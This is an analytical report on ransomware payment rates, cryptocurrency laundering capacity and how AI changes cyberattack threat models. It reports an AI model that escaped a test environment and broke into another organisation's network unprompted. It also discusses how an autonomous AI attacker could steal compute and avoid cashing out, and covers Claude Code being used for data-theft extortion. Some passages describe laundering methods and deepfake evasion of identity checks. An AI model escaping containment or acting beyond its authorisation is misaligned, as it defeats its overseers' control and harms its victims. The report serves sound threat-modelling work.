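The main sources give similar payment rates for 2025. Chainalysis puts the share of victims who paid at 28% and Verizon at 31%. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) gives 23%, but only for the third quarter, which was unusually low. Coveware's rate averaged 25% over the four quarters that roughly match Verizon's year.

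Advice may explain some of the remaining gap. Coveware tells its clients to start by assuming they won't pay, and many of the victims in Verizon's data had no such adviser.

Sophos' 48% is the share of victims with encrypted data who paid. Its *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports that 56% of attacks encrypted data. Multiplying the two suggests that victims paid in 27% of all attacks, in line with the other sources, though some victims without encrypted data may have paid too.

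Coveware's clients paid much less often than Sophos's respondents, even when attackers had encrypted their data. Coveware confirmed encryption in nearly nine out of ten cases in the third quarter of 2025. Overall, 23% of clients paid, and 19% of those who faced only data theft did, so about 23% of clients with encrypted data must have paid.

The median payments are harder to reconcile because they moved in opposite directions. Chainalysis's median rose from $12,738 to $59,556 in 2025, while Verizon's fell to $139,875, continuing a "multi-year decline" (Trent, 2026, *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*).

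Both can be right if small payments became rarer. Suppose six small firms pay $10,000 each in one year, and four larger firms pay $150,000 each. The median of all ten payments is $10,000, but an investigator who sees only the larger firms finds a median of $150,000. The next year, only two of the small firms pay, and the larger firms pay $140,000 each. The median of all payments rises to $140,000 and the investigator's median falls to $140,000, although no firm has paid more than before.

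The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* attributes the rise in Chainalysis's median payment to gangs concentrating on larger victims. This can be reconciled with Camichel's account of who gets attacked, because the median covers only victims who pay. Gangs could attack more small companies and still collect most of their payments from larger ones.

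### What LockBit's records show

Leaked records can show how many attacks end in payment without relying on leak sites or on victims who hired a particular firm. LockBit opened a new site in December 2024, ten months after police took over its systems, where anyone could become an affiliate for $777. In May 2025, somebody broke into the site and published its database, with records of more than four months of attacks and negotiations.

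Gray, Manatova and colleagues matched the database's records to payments on the blockchain (*From Lamborghinis to Ladas*), and Compass Security counted the chats (*LockBit Breach*, 2025).

| What the rate is a share of | Total | Paid | Payment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats (Compass Security) | 208 | 16 | 8% |
| Attacks that reached a company (Gray and colleagues) | 156 | 18 | 12% |
| Confirmed victims (Gray and colleagues) | 118 | 18 | 15% |
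| Victims who contacted the gang (Compass Security) | 97 | 16 | 16% |
| Victims who negotiated (Gray and colleagues) | 81 | 18 | 22% |

Estimates of the payment rate from the same leak therefore range from 8% to 22%, a wider spread than that between the Chainalysis, Verizon and Coveware figures. Even at the highest rate, nearly four in five victims who negotiated didn't pay. Compass Security warns that the data are incomplete and that LockBit may have deleted some successful cases.

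A payment rate is also a poor guide to income when a few payments make up most of the total. The 18 victims paid $2.46 million in total, of which one paid $2.1 million. The other 17 paid about $20,000 on average. Only ten of the 75 registered affiliates earned anything.

Gray and colleagues cite a fall in LockBit's payment rate from 54% to 11.5% as evidence that the 2024 police operation severely damaged the group. But the 54% is a share of affiliates, not of attacks. It comes from British police figures in which 80 of 148 affiliates may have received a ransom, so an affiliate who attacked 50 companies and got one payment would count as a complete success.

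It is fairer to compare affiliates in both periods. Ten of the 54 affiliates who built an attack on the new site were paid (19%), compared with at most 54% before. That is still a large fall, but the newer affiliates had only four months to collect a ransom, whereas the earlier figures cover about 20 months. The low fee may also have attracted less skilled criminals.

Gray and colleagues call the final step, from negotiation to payment, the "most critical bottleneck". A larger share of attempts in their data failed earlier, since only 13% of the 1,183 copies of the ransomware that affiliates prepared reached a company. But affiliates often prepared several copies for one target, so those failures wasted little work, whereas a refusal to pay wastes all the work that came before it. The refusals show how much a gang could gain from better persuasion, though it might also make more money by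 reaching more victims.

In the chats, affiliates initially demanded between $2,000 and $2 million, and some victims negotiated discounts of up to 80%. When one victim pleaded hardship, the affiliate produced the victim's own bank statement. Another affiliate based its demand on the victim's cyber insurance. Every victim who paid received a decryption tool, typically within four days of first making contact.

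### Why victims refuse

Better backups can explain only part of the fall in payment rates. Coveware says gangs began stealing data as well as encrypting it because payment rates had fallen as backups improved. But victims of data theft have also become less willing to pay, and a backup can't stop a gang from publishing stolen files.

The clearest evidence comes from a series of mass data thefts under the Cl0p brand. In each one, the attackers exploited a zero-day and encrypted nothing. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates how many victims paid, based on Coveware's own cases.

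| Software and year | Organisations affected | Share who paid | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% | At least 25 |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | Nearly 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded | None recorded |

The MOVEit theft affected about 20 times as many organisations as the GoAnywhere theft a few months earlier, but only two or three times as many paid. This is the best evidence that attackers' income can grow much more slowly than the number of victims.

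The kind of data stolen may explain part of the fall. Many MOVEit victims could work out for themselves what the attackers had taken, and the Cleo data wasn't very sensitive. Neither explanation fits the Oracle thefts of 2025, where victims generally couldn't tell what had been taken and the data was often sensitive. Coveware still saw some of the lowest levels of engagement and payment of any Cl0p campaign.

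Coveware attributes this to victims learning how little a payment buys. Paying doesn't remove the legal duty to report a breach or do much to prevent lawsuits, and nobody can verify that a criminal has deleted a file. When police took over LockBit's systems in 2024, they found data that the group had promised to delete.

Later cases strengthened the distrust. In June 2026, thieves stole customer records from Klue, a market-intelligence company. After somebody reportedly paid to have the data deleted, a second group that had samples of it threatened Klue's customers again, according to Coveware. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes a leak of the Silent Ransom Group's chats, which identified several victims who had paid to keep their breaches secret.

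Police action probably added to this distrust but can't have started it, because the payment rate had already collapsed in the MOVEit campaign, the year before the police operation against LockBit. Police have also helped break the trade into smaller groups. Victims can't check how an unknown criminal has behaved in the past, and some of the newer groups use ransomware that locks files in a way experts can undo for free.

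Sanctions give victims another reason not to pay, since paying a sanctioned criminal can be illegal. Western governments sanctioned LockBit's administrator in May 2024. Chainalysis lists regulatory scrutiny among the causes of lower payments, but there is no good estimate of its effect. Some victims may refuse to pay one gang because of sanctions but pay another.

The effect of insurance is even less clear. An insurer may provide expert negotiators who advise against paying, but it may also cover the ransom. The LockBit affiliate's use of one victim's policy shows that insurance can raise the demand. Trent argues that insurance helps sustain the ransom market. The security company GuidePoint says that many of its clients have insurance and that this can affect whether they pay (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*).

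### How gangs have responded

Some gangs have become more aggressive. Arete told Chainalysis that they contact victims' employees and customers, and search the stolen files to make more specific threats. Coveware reports that some have made hoax emergency calls that send armed police to executives' homes. Such tactics can backfire because they give victims a reason not to start negotiating.

Other gangs have looked for richer victims. Veeam reports that in 2025 the Medusa ransomware group offered a BBC employee 15% of a ransom for access through his work computer, then raised the offer to 25%. On a $1 million ransom, that would be $150,000 to $250,000, hundreds of times the average price of a foothold. Coveware thinks shrinking profits are pushing gangs towards large companies, which are harder to get into. If so, trouble getting paid has made access to large companies scarce, even though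 ordinary footholds are cheap.

Attackers can still make a lot of money by stealing data without encrypting it, if the data is sensitive enough. Silent Ransom Group, which targets law firms, extracted large payments this way in 2026. Ransomware.live's *Negotiation Chats* lists two of its negotiations from early that year, in which the demand fell from $1.8 million to $1.33 million and from $1.45 million to $200,000, though a final demand isn't proof of payment. The Hacker News' *U.S. Government Entity Paid Kairos $1 Million in Data-Theft Extortion Case* (2026) reports that a US government body paid about $1 million to Kairos, a group that apparently never encrypts anything.

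### Does AI make victims likelier to pay?

In August 2025, Anthropic described the best-known case of AI-assisted extortion. One operator had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The operator threatened to publish the data instead of encrypting it. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote each victim a tailored ransom note. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

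Anthropic didn't say whether anyone paid. If the victims had paid as often as Coveware's data-theft clients did that quarter, about three of the 17 would have. The case is good evidence that AI saves labour, since one person did work that would normally take a team, but it isn't evidence that victims are more likely to pay a demand written by AI.

Matching each ransom to what the victim would pay could raise a gang's income without making anyone more willing to pay. Suppose the most that four victims would pay is $50,000, $100,000, $200,000 and $400,000. A gang that demands $200,000 from each collects $400,000 from two victims. A gang that knows each victim's limit could collect up to $750,000 from all four. LockBit's affiliates already looked through some victims' finances, but a model could do this for every victim. It could also look for the most damaging documents, as Carlini and colleagues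 had one do with the Enron emails.

AI negotiators seem less valuable. According to Chainalysis, researchers saw ransomware groups experimenting with AI-driven negotiation interfaces in mid-2025, but nobody has published payment rates for victims who dealt with one. They would probably save little labour, at least for LockBit. Its 208 chats contained 4,423 messages, or about 21 per chat, and a person could write 21 messages in an afternoon. Much of the delay came from affiliates waiting for LockBit's administrator to decrypt sample files, sometimes until the next day.

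The main problem with charging victims to keep stolen data private is that they can't check whether the attacker has deleted it, and a more persuasive negotiator can't fix that either. The volunteers in Gressel and colleagues' experiment trusted an AI they believed was a person, but they had no lawyer telling them that the other side was a criminal, and a company's negotiating team usually has one.

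AI could help gangs more by changing which kind of extortion is worth the effort. Coveware says Silent Ransom Group largely gave up encryption, which takes a lot of labour to deploy. If AI did that work, gangs could go back to encrypting servers and extorting victims who need them restored.

Suppose a gang has 4,000 working hours a year and plenty of footholds. If it only steals data, each victim takes 50 hours and 15% pay, so it gets 12 payments a year. If it also encrypts the network, each victim takes 200 hours in total and 30% pay, so it gets six. If AI cuts these times to 40 and 60 hours, data theft alone brings 15 payments and theft with encryption brings 20. The result depends on how much encryption raises the payment rate. The effect appears large in Sophos's figures and small in Coveware's.

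Leaked records from another gang, The Gentlemen, show that it used AI, but not that AI helped it get paid. An administrator of the gang acknowledged a leak of its internal data in May 2026, according to Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke the Gentlemen*. Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) analysed 3,366 of the leaked messages, confirmed 66 victims and found "AI-assisted operations", a phrase that could cover anything from writing code to writing ransom demands.

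### Did takings rise in 2026?

Ransomware gangs claimed a record number of victims on their leak sites in the third quarter of 2026, though counts differ. Check Point counted 2,830 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*), while GuidePoint counted 2,760. Comparitech counted 2,627 (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*). Check Point's count was a third higher than in the first quarter.

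GuidePoint's own cases repeat the pattern of 2025. It handled 29 ransomware negotiations in the third quarter, up from 18 a year earlier, but the share of clients who paid fell from 50% to just under 21%. The average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000. Clients therefore paid about $1.9 million in total, down from $2.2 million, despite the increase in cases. Hinton points out that the numbers of cases are small. Only about six clients paid, and three more payments would have raised the rate to 31%.

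Coveware's cases suggest the opposite. Multiplying the payment rate by the average payment gives the average amount gangs took per case, including cases in which they got nothing.

| Quarter | Payment rate | Average payment | Average taken per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 23% | $377,000 | $87,000 |
| Fourth, 2025 | 20% | $592,000 | $118,000 |
| First, 2026 | 23% | $681,000 | $157,000 |
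| Second, 2026 | 19% | $1,881,000 | $357,000 |
| Third, 2026 | About 20% | $1,025,000 | $205,000 |

Takings per case more than doubled in a year, even though the payment rate fell slightly. This counts against the idea that low payment rates prevent gangs from earning more. But a few very large payments drove much of the increase in 2026, so this finding may not apply to ransomware as a whole.

AI also probably doesn't explain the largest of those payments. Silent Ransom Group got into law firms by phoning staff and posing as IT support, and sometimes by sending people to the office. Voice-cloning tools might have helped with the calls, but the method depends heavily on human effort.

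Arete (2026) also reports that the median payment in its cases from the first quarter of 2026 was higher than in 2025, although the median demand was lower. Gangs may have become better at judging what victims could pay, but a different mix of victims could also explain the change.

None of these figures can show whether the autumn's AI-driven attacks raised attackers' income. The NCSC dated the rise in such attacks to September, so it could have affected only the last month of the third quarter. Some of the best-known attacks, such as the one on the European Commission, involved no known ransom demand. Coveware published its figures for the last quarter of 2025 in early February 2026, so the first good evidence about autumn 2026 may come in early 2027.

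If total payments in those figures rise roughly in line with the number of victims, that would suggest that gangs had been short of labour and that AI has relieved the shortage.

### The forecast of more profitable ransomware

*Ransomware 3.0* forecasts that AI will make extortion more profitable by cutting its cost, but the saving on an average victim would be small. If an attack takes 200 hours at $25 an hour, the labour costs $5,000, while gangs took in about $102,500 per claimed victim in 2025. Eliminating the labour cost would raise profit per victim by only about 5%, so most of the gain would have to come from attacking more victims.

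The saving matters much more for small companies. If a small company has a 20% chance of paying $10,000, attacking it brings in $2,000 on average, which is less than the cost of the labour. If AI did the work for $100 and the foothold cost $439, the gang would make an average profit of about $1,460.

The Akira gang has already shown that making many modest demands can work. In the summer of 2025, it exploited a single flaw to attack record numbers of companies, mostly mid-sized, and it accounted for 34% of Coveware's cases that quarter. Its demands were generally lower than those of gangs that pursued large companies, but its victims paid more often than average. AI could let many other gangs copy this approach with even smaller companies, but their profits would shrink if those companies learned to refuse to pay, as Cl0p's victims did.

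## Laundering the money

Launderers seem to have plenty of spare capacity for ransoms, so they take a share of a ransomware gang's income but do little to limit its attacks. Laundering limits bank fraud far more, because banks can take the money back while it is still moving. In thefts of a billion dollars or more, it limits how much the thieves keep and how soon they can spend it.

### Following $120,000 along two routes

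In the earlier example, the affiliate received $120,000 in cryptocurrency. Nobody can reverse that payment, and if it was made in bitcoin, nobody can freeze the coins in the affiliate's own wallet. But investigators can trace the coins, so the affiliate tries to break the trail. The criminals behind the Robbinhood ransomware tried to do this by using mixing services, which pool many people's coins, and by swapping one cryptocurrency for another, according to the US Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026).

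The affiliate runs the greatest risk when cashing out. Large exchanges check their customers' identities and can freeze a deposit. Swapping the coins for a stablecoin, a token designed to stay worth one dollar, is also risky because the issuer can freeze the token.

One way to avoid both is to sell the coins to someone who accepts their criminal origin. A Chainalysis study republished by Asia Times found that dealers sell such coins for as much as 10–20% below the market rate. At those discounts, the affiliate would get $96,000 to $108,000, less the dealer's cut, and the buyer would bear the risk of a freeze.

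Suppose a thief instead takes $120,000 from a company's bank account. At $9,000 per mule, the thief needs 14 mules, and a bank can hold or reverse each transfer until the mule moves the money on. The Treasury describes a Maryland man who passed on the proceeds of romance scams and email fraud, usually for a cut of 20% or more. In another case, American launderers kept about 20% of the money that Nigerian blackmailers extorted, converted the rest to bitcoin and sent it to a middleman, who also took a share.

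At a 20% fee, the bank thief receives $96,000 if every transfer gets through and $64,000 if banks stop a third of the money. Once a mule has bought bitcoin, the rest of the route looks much like the affiliate's.

### Room for more ransoms

Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020. The ransoms it traced came to about 1% of that, so launderers could handle twice as many ransoms with about 1% more business. Chinese-language networks, which advertise mostly on the messaging service Telegram, took in $16.1 billion, or about $44 million a day. At that rate, they could process a year's ransoms in 19 days.

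These estimates are uncertain. Another tracing firm, TRM Labs, put the amount processed by Chinese networks at more than $100 billion, according to a Senate Banking Committee document. That is six times Chainalysis's figure for those networks and more than Chainalysis's total for all launderers. The two firms are probably counting different things. By either count, ransoms are a small part of the money laundered.

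Other customers help pay for this capacity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks*, China limits how much of its currency people may exchange each year. Some people want more dollars than they can legally buy. A broker can collect dollars from criminals in the United States and sell the dollars there to a Chinese buyer, who pays in renminbi in China.

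Suppose a drug gang gives a broker $100,000 and the broker agrees to return $95,000. If a Chinese buyer pays the equivalent of $110,000 for the gang's $100,000, the broker makes $15,000, of which $10,000 comes from the buyer. The Treasury says Chinese buyers' demand for dollars lets Chinese networks charge criminals less than other launderers do.

### Thefts too big to launder quickly

North Korea's thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges test whether launderers run out of capacity. In February 2025 its hackers stole almost $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. They had to pause the laundering when eXch, a service that didn't check identities, couldn't handle the volume, according to Teiss' *North Korean Hackers Rapidly Laundering $1B Stolen from Bybit*. But The Record reported that it soon resumed, apparently faster than before. Lawfare's *The World's Underground Bankers* put the early pace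 of laundering at roughly $100 million a day.

At that pace, the launderers would have finished in 15 days. Turning the coins into cash seems to have taken much longer. Owen and També (2026), in *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity*, cite a finding by international sanctions monitors that North Korea had cashed out all the Bybit money by September. If that took the full seven months, the average was about $7 million a day. The higher figure is for moving coins between wallets and services, which software can do. Cashing out requires finding people to buy the coins.

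North Korea's own wait may have been shorter. According to the Security Alliance (2025), Chinese launderers paid it up front for the coins, minus a fee, and took on the risk that the coins would be frozen. They limited that risk by splitting the money into sums as small as $30,000. Only 5% of the 11,633 wallets they used ever held $1 million or more. Under this arrangement, the amount that can be laundered depends partly on how much of their own money launderers are willing to risk.

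Laundering capacity may have grown in response to earlier thefts. CoinDesk (2025) reported in March that Ari Redbord of TRM Labs thought North Korea was stealing more than it could cash out, which left money sitting in wallets. Redbord also told The Record that the speed of the Bybit laundering suggested North Korea or the Chinese networks had expanded their capacity.

The Binance theft of 29 October 2026 was about four times as large. Thieves took $6.3 billion, most of it in about 20 minutes. US authorities blame North Korea, which denies involvement. The stablecoin issuers Tether and Circle froze $1.8 billion within 40 minutes of the main theft, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). The frozen total later reached about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the amount stolen, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services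 to move Binance haul* (2026).

The day after the theft, TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* put the attackers' remaining holdings at $2.4 billion, all in assets that no issuer can freeze. Cashing that out at $7 million a day would take about 11 months. Redbord expects the laundering to take months or even years.

By late November, launderers had moved more than $600 million through THORChain, a decentralised exchange, though that estimate may count some coins twice. They had put another $342 million through a coinjoin service, a type of mixer. Neither step turns the coins into cash, and the tracing firm Elliptic says the launderers will still need someone, such as a broker, to do that.

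Slow laundering hasn't stopped North Korea from stealing. TRM Labs attributes $7.4 billion of thefts in 2026 to the country, about $1 billion of it from targets other than Binance. A state can hold stolen bitcoin for years, and the Binance haul equals about a sixth of North Korea's estimated annual output. As Redbord says, North Korea doesn't have to cash out much of the haul to make the theft worthwhile.

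### Do fees rise when services close?

If laundering were the bottleneck, launderers could charge high fees, and the fees should rise when police or regulators close a service. The available fee figures are for very different jobs.

| Job | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping stolen coins on THORChain | Under 0.2% | Estimated fees from the Binance laundering |
| Escaping a freezable stablecoin in a hurry | 12% | One series of trades after the Binance theft |
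| Selling coins of criminal origin | Up to 10–20% | Dealers' discounts |
| Moving fraud proceeds through mules | About 20% or more | Two US criminal cases |

The THORChain figure comes from TRM Labs' estimate that the exchange earned up to $1 million in fees from the Binance laundering. Moving the coins costs almost nothing when software does it, but laundering gets expensive at the steps where the money might be frozen or someone might go to prison.

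*Binance's $6.4 billion hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026) reports that the thieves turned $325 million of Tether's stablecoin into about $285 million of ether, a loss of about 12%. It treats the $40 million loss as what the thieves paid to avoid having the funds frozen. But selling that much in a hurry also lowers the price the seller gets, so the loss doesn't necessarily mean that launderers were scarce.

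The mule fee is twice the 10% commission in Florêncio and Herley's example, but this is weak evidence of a growing shortage of mules. Their mule thought the job was legitimate, and someone who knows they are laundering money can ask for more. For North Korea's thefts, the researcher Tay Monahan offered 15% as an optimistic assumption for the total lost to freezes, fees and brokers, according to CryptoSlate's *North Korea’s hackers could have laundered as much as $1.5 billion*.

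The closure of Huione, a Cambodian business group, comes closer to a test of what happens when a service disappears. Its marketplace on Telegram let launderers advertise and held customers' money until both sides completed a deal. Telegram removed the marketplace in May 2025, and Cambodia's central bank announced the liquidation of Huione's payments business that December. Chainalysis found that the launderers carried on without interruption, because most already advertised on several platforms. Chainalysis did not compare their fees before and after, so the closure may still have made laundering more expensive.

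Sanctions on mixing services had a similar result. TRM Labs' *North Korea and the Industrialization of Cryptocurrency Theft* reports that after the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash and Sinbad, North Korea's laundering became more complex and Chinese intermediaries took over much of it. TRM Labs' *Bybit Hack Update* adds that North Korea switches services as enforcement changes but keeps largely the same basic method. The sanctions probably raised costs, since an intermediary charges a fee that a thief using a mixer directly would not pay.

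Freezing stolen money seems to hurt thieves more than closing a service they use. After Huione closed, launderers moved to another marketplace, whereas freezes cut the Binance thieves off from 45% of what they had stolen.

### Forged identities and automated mules

AI could ease the shortage of usable accounts by making it cheaper to open them. The US Treasury reports that criminals have opened accounts with identities that appear to be AI-made, then used the accounts to launder money from other frauds. This is direct evidence of AI in laundering, but the Treasury doesn't say how many such accounts there are or how much money they moved. Forgery was also possible before generative AI. In 2018, people laundering money for North Korea passed exchanges' identity checks with doctored photographs.

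Face checks are harder to pass. Owen and També describe two kinds of mule account for sale. The seller of the cheaper kind hands over the login details and disappears, so the account becomes useless if the exchange asks its owner to copy gestures on camera. The seller of the more expensive kind stays in touch and can pass the check in person. A compliance specialist told them that criminals would need a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of someone's face or voice, to pass the check with a cheaper account.

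Suppose the cheaper account costs $50, the more expensive one costs $500, and each moves $7,000 before somebody closes it. A reliable deepfake would cut the cost from 7% of the money moved to less than 1%. If banks grew suspicious of the cheaper accounts and closed them after $1,000, the cost would be 5%, and the criminal would need seven times as many accounts. The saving therefore depends on how much money an account can move before it attracts attention, and a deepfake helps only with the identity check.

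Recruiting and managing mules was partly automated long before chatbots. An older SecurityWeek column, *Inside the The Mule Network*, describes recruiters who tracked their mules with customer-management software. One recruiter could already run several operations in different countries and languages. AI could reduce the labour further.

AI may help launderers more with disputes over frozen money. An exchange employee told Owen and També that launderers linked to North Korea used to give up after a refusal. They may now submit 50 to 70 complaints about one held payment, in polished English that could come from a writing tool. Investigators said North Korea also gets real account holders to complain, but these mules usually want no further part in it once they learn who they are working for. Launderers would not have that problem with an AI system.

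Neither example shows how much more money criminals launder because of AI. The FBI received more than 9,000 complaints involving AI in the first seven months of 2025, but they concern scams, and most contain no information about how the money moved afterwards.

### Speed on both sides

AI helps less where ordinary software already moves the money. By late 2025, dealers in criminals' cryptocurrency cleared their largest transfers in 1.6 minutes on average. North Korean hackers set up wallets in advance to distribute stolen cryptocurrency automatically.

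Even so, greater speed could be worth a lot in a theft like Binance's, where issuers could still freeze $1.8 billion in stablecoins about 40 minutes after the main theft. A faster thief might have exchanged more of it, though selling so much at once would probably have cost more than 12%. Issuers could respond by automating their freezes, at the risk of freezing innocent customers' money.

Banks and governments use AI too. The US Treasury says that an improved process using AI helped it recover more than $1 billion from cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year. That figure doesn't show how much the Treasury would have recovered without AI, and stopping a bad cheque is easier than following money through several countries. TRM Labs sells an AI platform to investigators, but that isn't evidence that they recover more money with it.

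### Where people are still needed

Moving money through mules was still mostly manual at the end of 2025, according to Chainalysis. The dealers in criminal coins took 236 days from their first known transaction to process $1 billion, while mule networks took 1,277 days. One vendor warned in an advertisement that same-day jobs depended on mule availability and added a surcharge of about $4,220 for long trips. This is only one advertisement, but it is consistent with a shortage of people.

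Some of that work is physical. Brokers hand over cash in person, and couriers collect cash and gold or carry money to banks. Somebody also has to take the legal risk. Advertisements recruiting people to rent out their accounts warn that the account holder will bear the legal consequences. A forged identity keeps a real person's name off the account, but a person still has to collect the cash.

Launderers also depend on their customers' trust, and marketplaces such as Huione's helped build it by letting customers review vendors. AI could write thousands of fake reviews, which would make trustworthy launderers harder to find and might leave criminals more dependent on people they already know.

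Cheaper laundering would therefore help some criminals much more than others. Even if laundering were free, the affiliate in the earlier example would earn only 18% more. A bank thief who is short of mule accounts could double his takings by doubling the number of accounts, even if the fee stayed at 20%. The Binance thieves already hold more than they can quickly cash out, so extra capacity would mainly let them cash out sooner.

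## What this means for threat models

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want and what they would have to do to get it. Most evidence so far concerns criminals who attack for money, and they must complete every step of the attack chain. Spies and saboteurs can stop earlier, so the same improvement in AI may help them much more.

### What each kind of attacker needs

| Step | Criminal after money | Spy | Saboteur | AI system acting without a human user |
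|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Almost any company will do | Particular organisations | Particular organisations, or as many as possible | Depends on its aim |
| Taking control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staying hidden | Until the demand or transfer | For months or years | Until the strike | From its developer as well as its victims |
| Getting paid | Yes | No | No | Only if it needs money |
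| Laundering | Yes | No | No | Only if it needs ordinary currency |

The columns describe attackers' aims rather than types of organisation. North Korea, for example, is a state, but when it robs a cryptocurrency exchange it needs launderers, as other thieves do.

A spy or saboteur succeeds once they control the right systems, so they benefit fully when AI makes it easier to gain access and control. Suppose a spy agency wants files from 100 organisations, gets into 20 and takes control in 10. If AI doubles its chance of success at both steps, it gets files from 40 instead of 10. The same tool would give an extortion gang control of four times as many networks, but the gang would earn no more if the number of victims willing to pay stayed the same.

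Even if AI makes hacking easier, other things may still limit attackers. Stolen files are of little use until somebody reads them, so a spy agency may be limited by how much its analysts can read, unless AI also does the reading. A state that could already black out a rival's cities may hold back because it fears retaliation. Better hacking tools don't remove that fear, though it could weaken if so many attackers used the same tool that nobody could tell who was responsible.

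An AI system acting alone would need computing power instead of wages. It could steal this, as people have done by running ARTEX on hijacked AI accounts. If it could pay suppliers in cryptocurrency, it could also avoid cashing out, the step at which criminals still depend most on other people. There is little evidence about such attackers. In July 2026, a model escaped a test environment and broke into another organisation's network without anyone telling it to, but this doesn't show that an AI system could survive for long once people were looking for it.

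### More victims without more money

Criminals' income is a poor measure of harm, as an example using round figures from 2025 shows. Suppose gangs attack 8,000 victims in a year and 28% of them pay a total of $820 million, an average of about $366,000 each. AI then lets the gangs attack 50% more victims.

| | Before | Payment rate stays at 28% | Number of payers stays at 2,240 |
|---|---|---|---|
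| Victims | 8,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Victims who pay | 2,240 | 3,360 | 2,240 |
| Gangs' takings | $820 million | $1.23 billion | $820 million |
| Victims harmed without paying | 5,760 | 8,640 | 9,760 |

In the last column, getting paid is a hard limit, so AI does not increase total ransom payments, but 4,000 more organisations have to rebuild their systems. If each attack costs its victim $500,000 in repairs and lost business, that damage rises from $4 billion to $6 billion. Measuring only ransom payments would miss this increase.

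The example is only illustrative, because the real figure of 8,000 counts leak-site claims, not attacks. It also assumes that gangs would keep attacking if they made less per victim on average. They probably would, because the average would only fall from $102,500 to about $68,000, which is still far more than a typical attack costs.

### The attack on Jaguar Land Rover

In late August 2025, a cyberattack forced the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover to shut down its computer systems and stop production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that grades cyber incidents by cost, estimated the loss to the UK at £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. More than 5,000 British organisations lost money, although the attackers had hit only Jaguar Land Rover. Most of the others were suppliers and dealers that lost business when the factories stopped.

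No one has reported that the attackers earned anything. InternetUA's *Найдорожча кібератака в історії Британії* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that they told the company not to contact the British authorities and promised to be in touch within 72 hours, but never demanded money. The attack caused an estimated loss of about $2.5 billion, three times the ransom payments Chainalysis traced from all victims worldwide that year.

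A loose group of cybercriminals first claimed the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, but investigators now suspect Russian hackers, according to *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026), The Star's reprint of a New York Times article. The hackers had entered through flaws in outdated software months earlier and waited to attack until just before a major launch of new cars. British investigators lean towards thinking the aim was economic damage. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover* that experts also point to the unusual ransomware and to efforts to hide who was responsible.

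The lack of a ransom demand doesn't by itself prove sabotage, since extortionists might have given up when the company called in the police. In either case, the attackers caused the most expensive cyber incident in British history without being paid, whether because they never wanted money or because they failed to get it.

The £1.9 billion is an estimate from a model, made in October 2025 before the company had fully recovered. The Cyber Monitoring Centre put the loss to Jaguar Land Rover's UK manufacturing at £108 million for each week of halted production, or £540 million over five weeks. The New York Times put the company's own losses at about $350 million, roughly half as much, so either the two figures count different things or one of them is badly wrong. Even if the true total were half of the £1.9 billion, it would still exceed the year's traced ransoms.

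### Estimating uplift one step at a time

Researchers have begun to build models that estimate harm directly instead of inferring it from what criminals earn. The most detailed for cyberattacks is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by researchers at SaferAI and other organisations. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) counts it among the small number of publications on which the field rests. The model covers nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage, and calculates each one as

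annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of succeeding at each MITRE ATT&CK tactic the attack requires. The researchers first estimated every number for a world without useful AI. They then asked how each would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve progressively harder tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

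Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. They estimated separately, discussed their reasons and then estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds.

With the best AI of late 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor drove the increase in all seven. Among the attack steps, AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage. The study found no clear sign that AI would let ransomware attackers move up from small companies to large ones.

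The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver, which seems to be evidence against the labour view, because saving labour should let each attacker make more attempts. The simulated experts thought police attention and a lack of infrastructure would limit this number. But they were worst at estimating quantities like this one. In the scenario that both they and human experts estimated, their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, while their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a far larger increase in total harm, in some cases more than ten times larger.

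The equation is a version of the funnel model, so it doesn't account for footholds that nobody has time to use. The researchers ran into this problem with access brokers. Brokers do little damage until somebody else uses the logins they sell, so the researchers had to assume how often that happens. If a broker sells 1,000 logins and buyers have time to use only 50, selling another 1,000 adds almost no harm, but a model with a fixed 5% usage rate would double the estimated harm. The researchers suggest linking the broker model to the ransomware model, which would help only if the linked model also limited how many logins buyers could use.

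### Why 0.084 and 0.60 can describe the same attack

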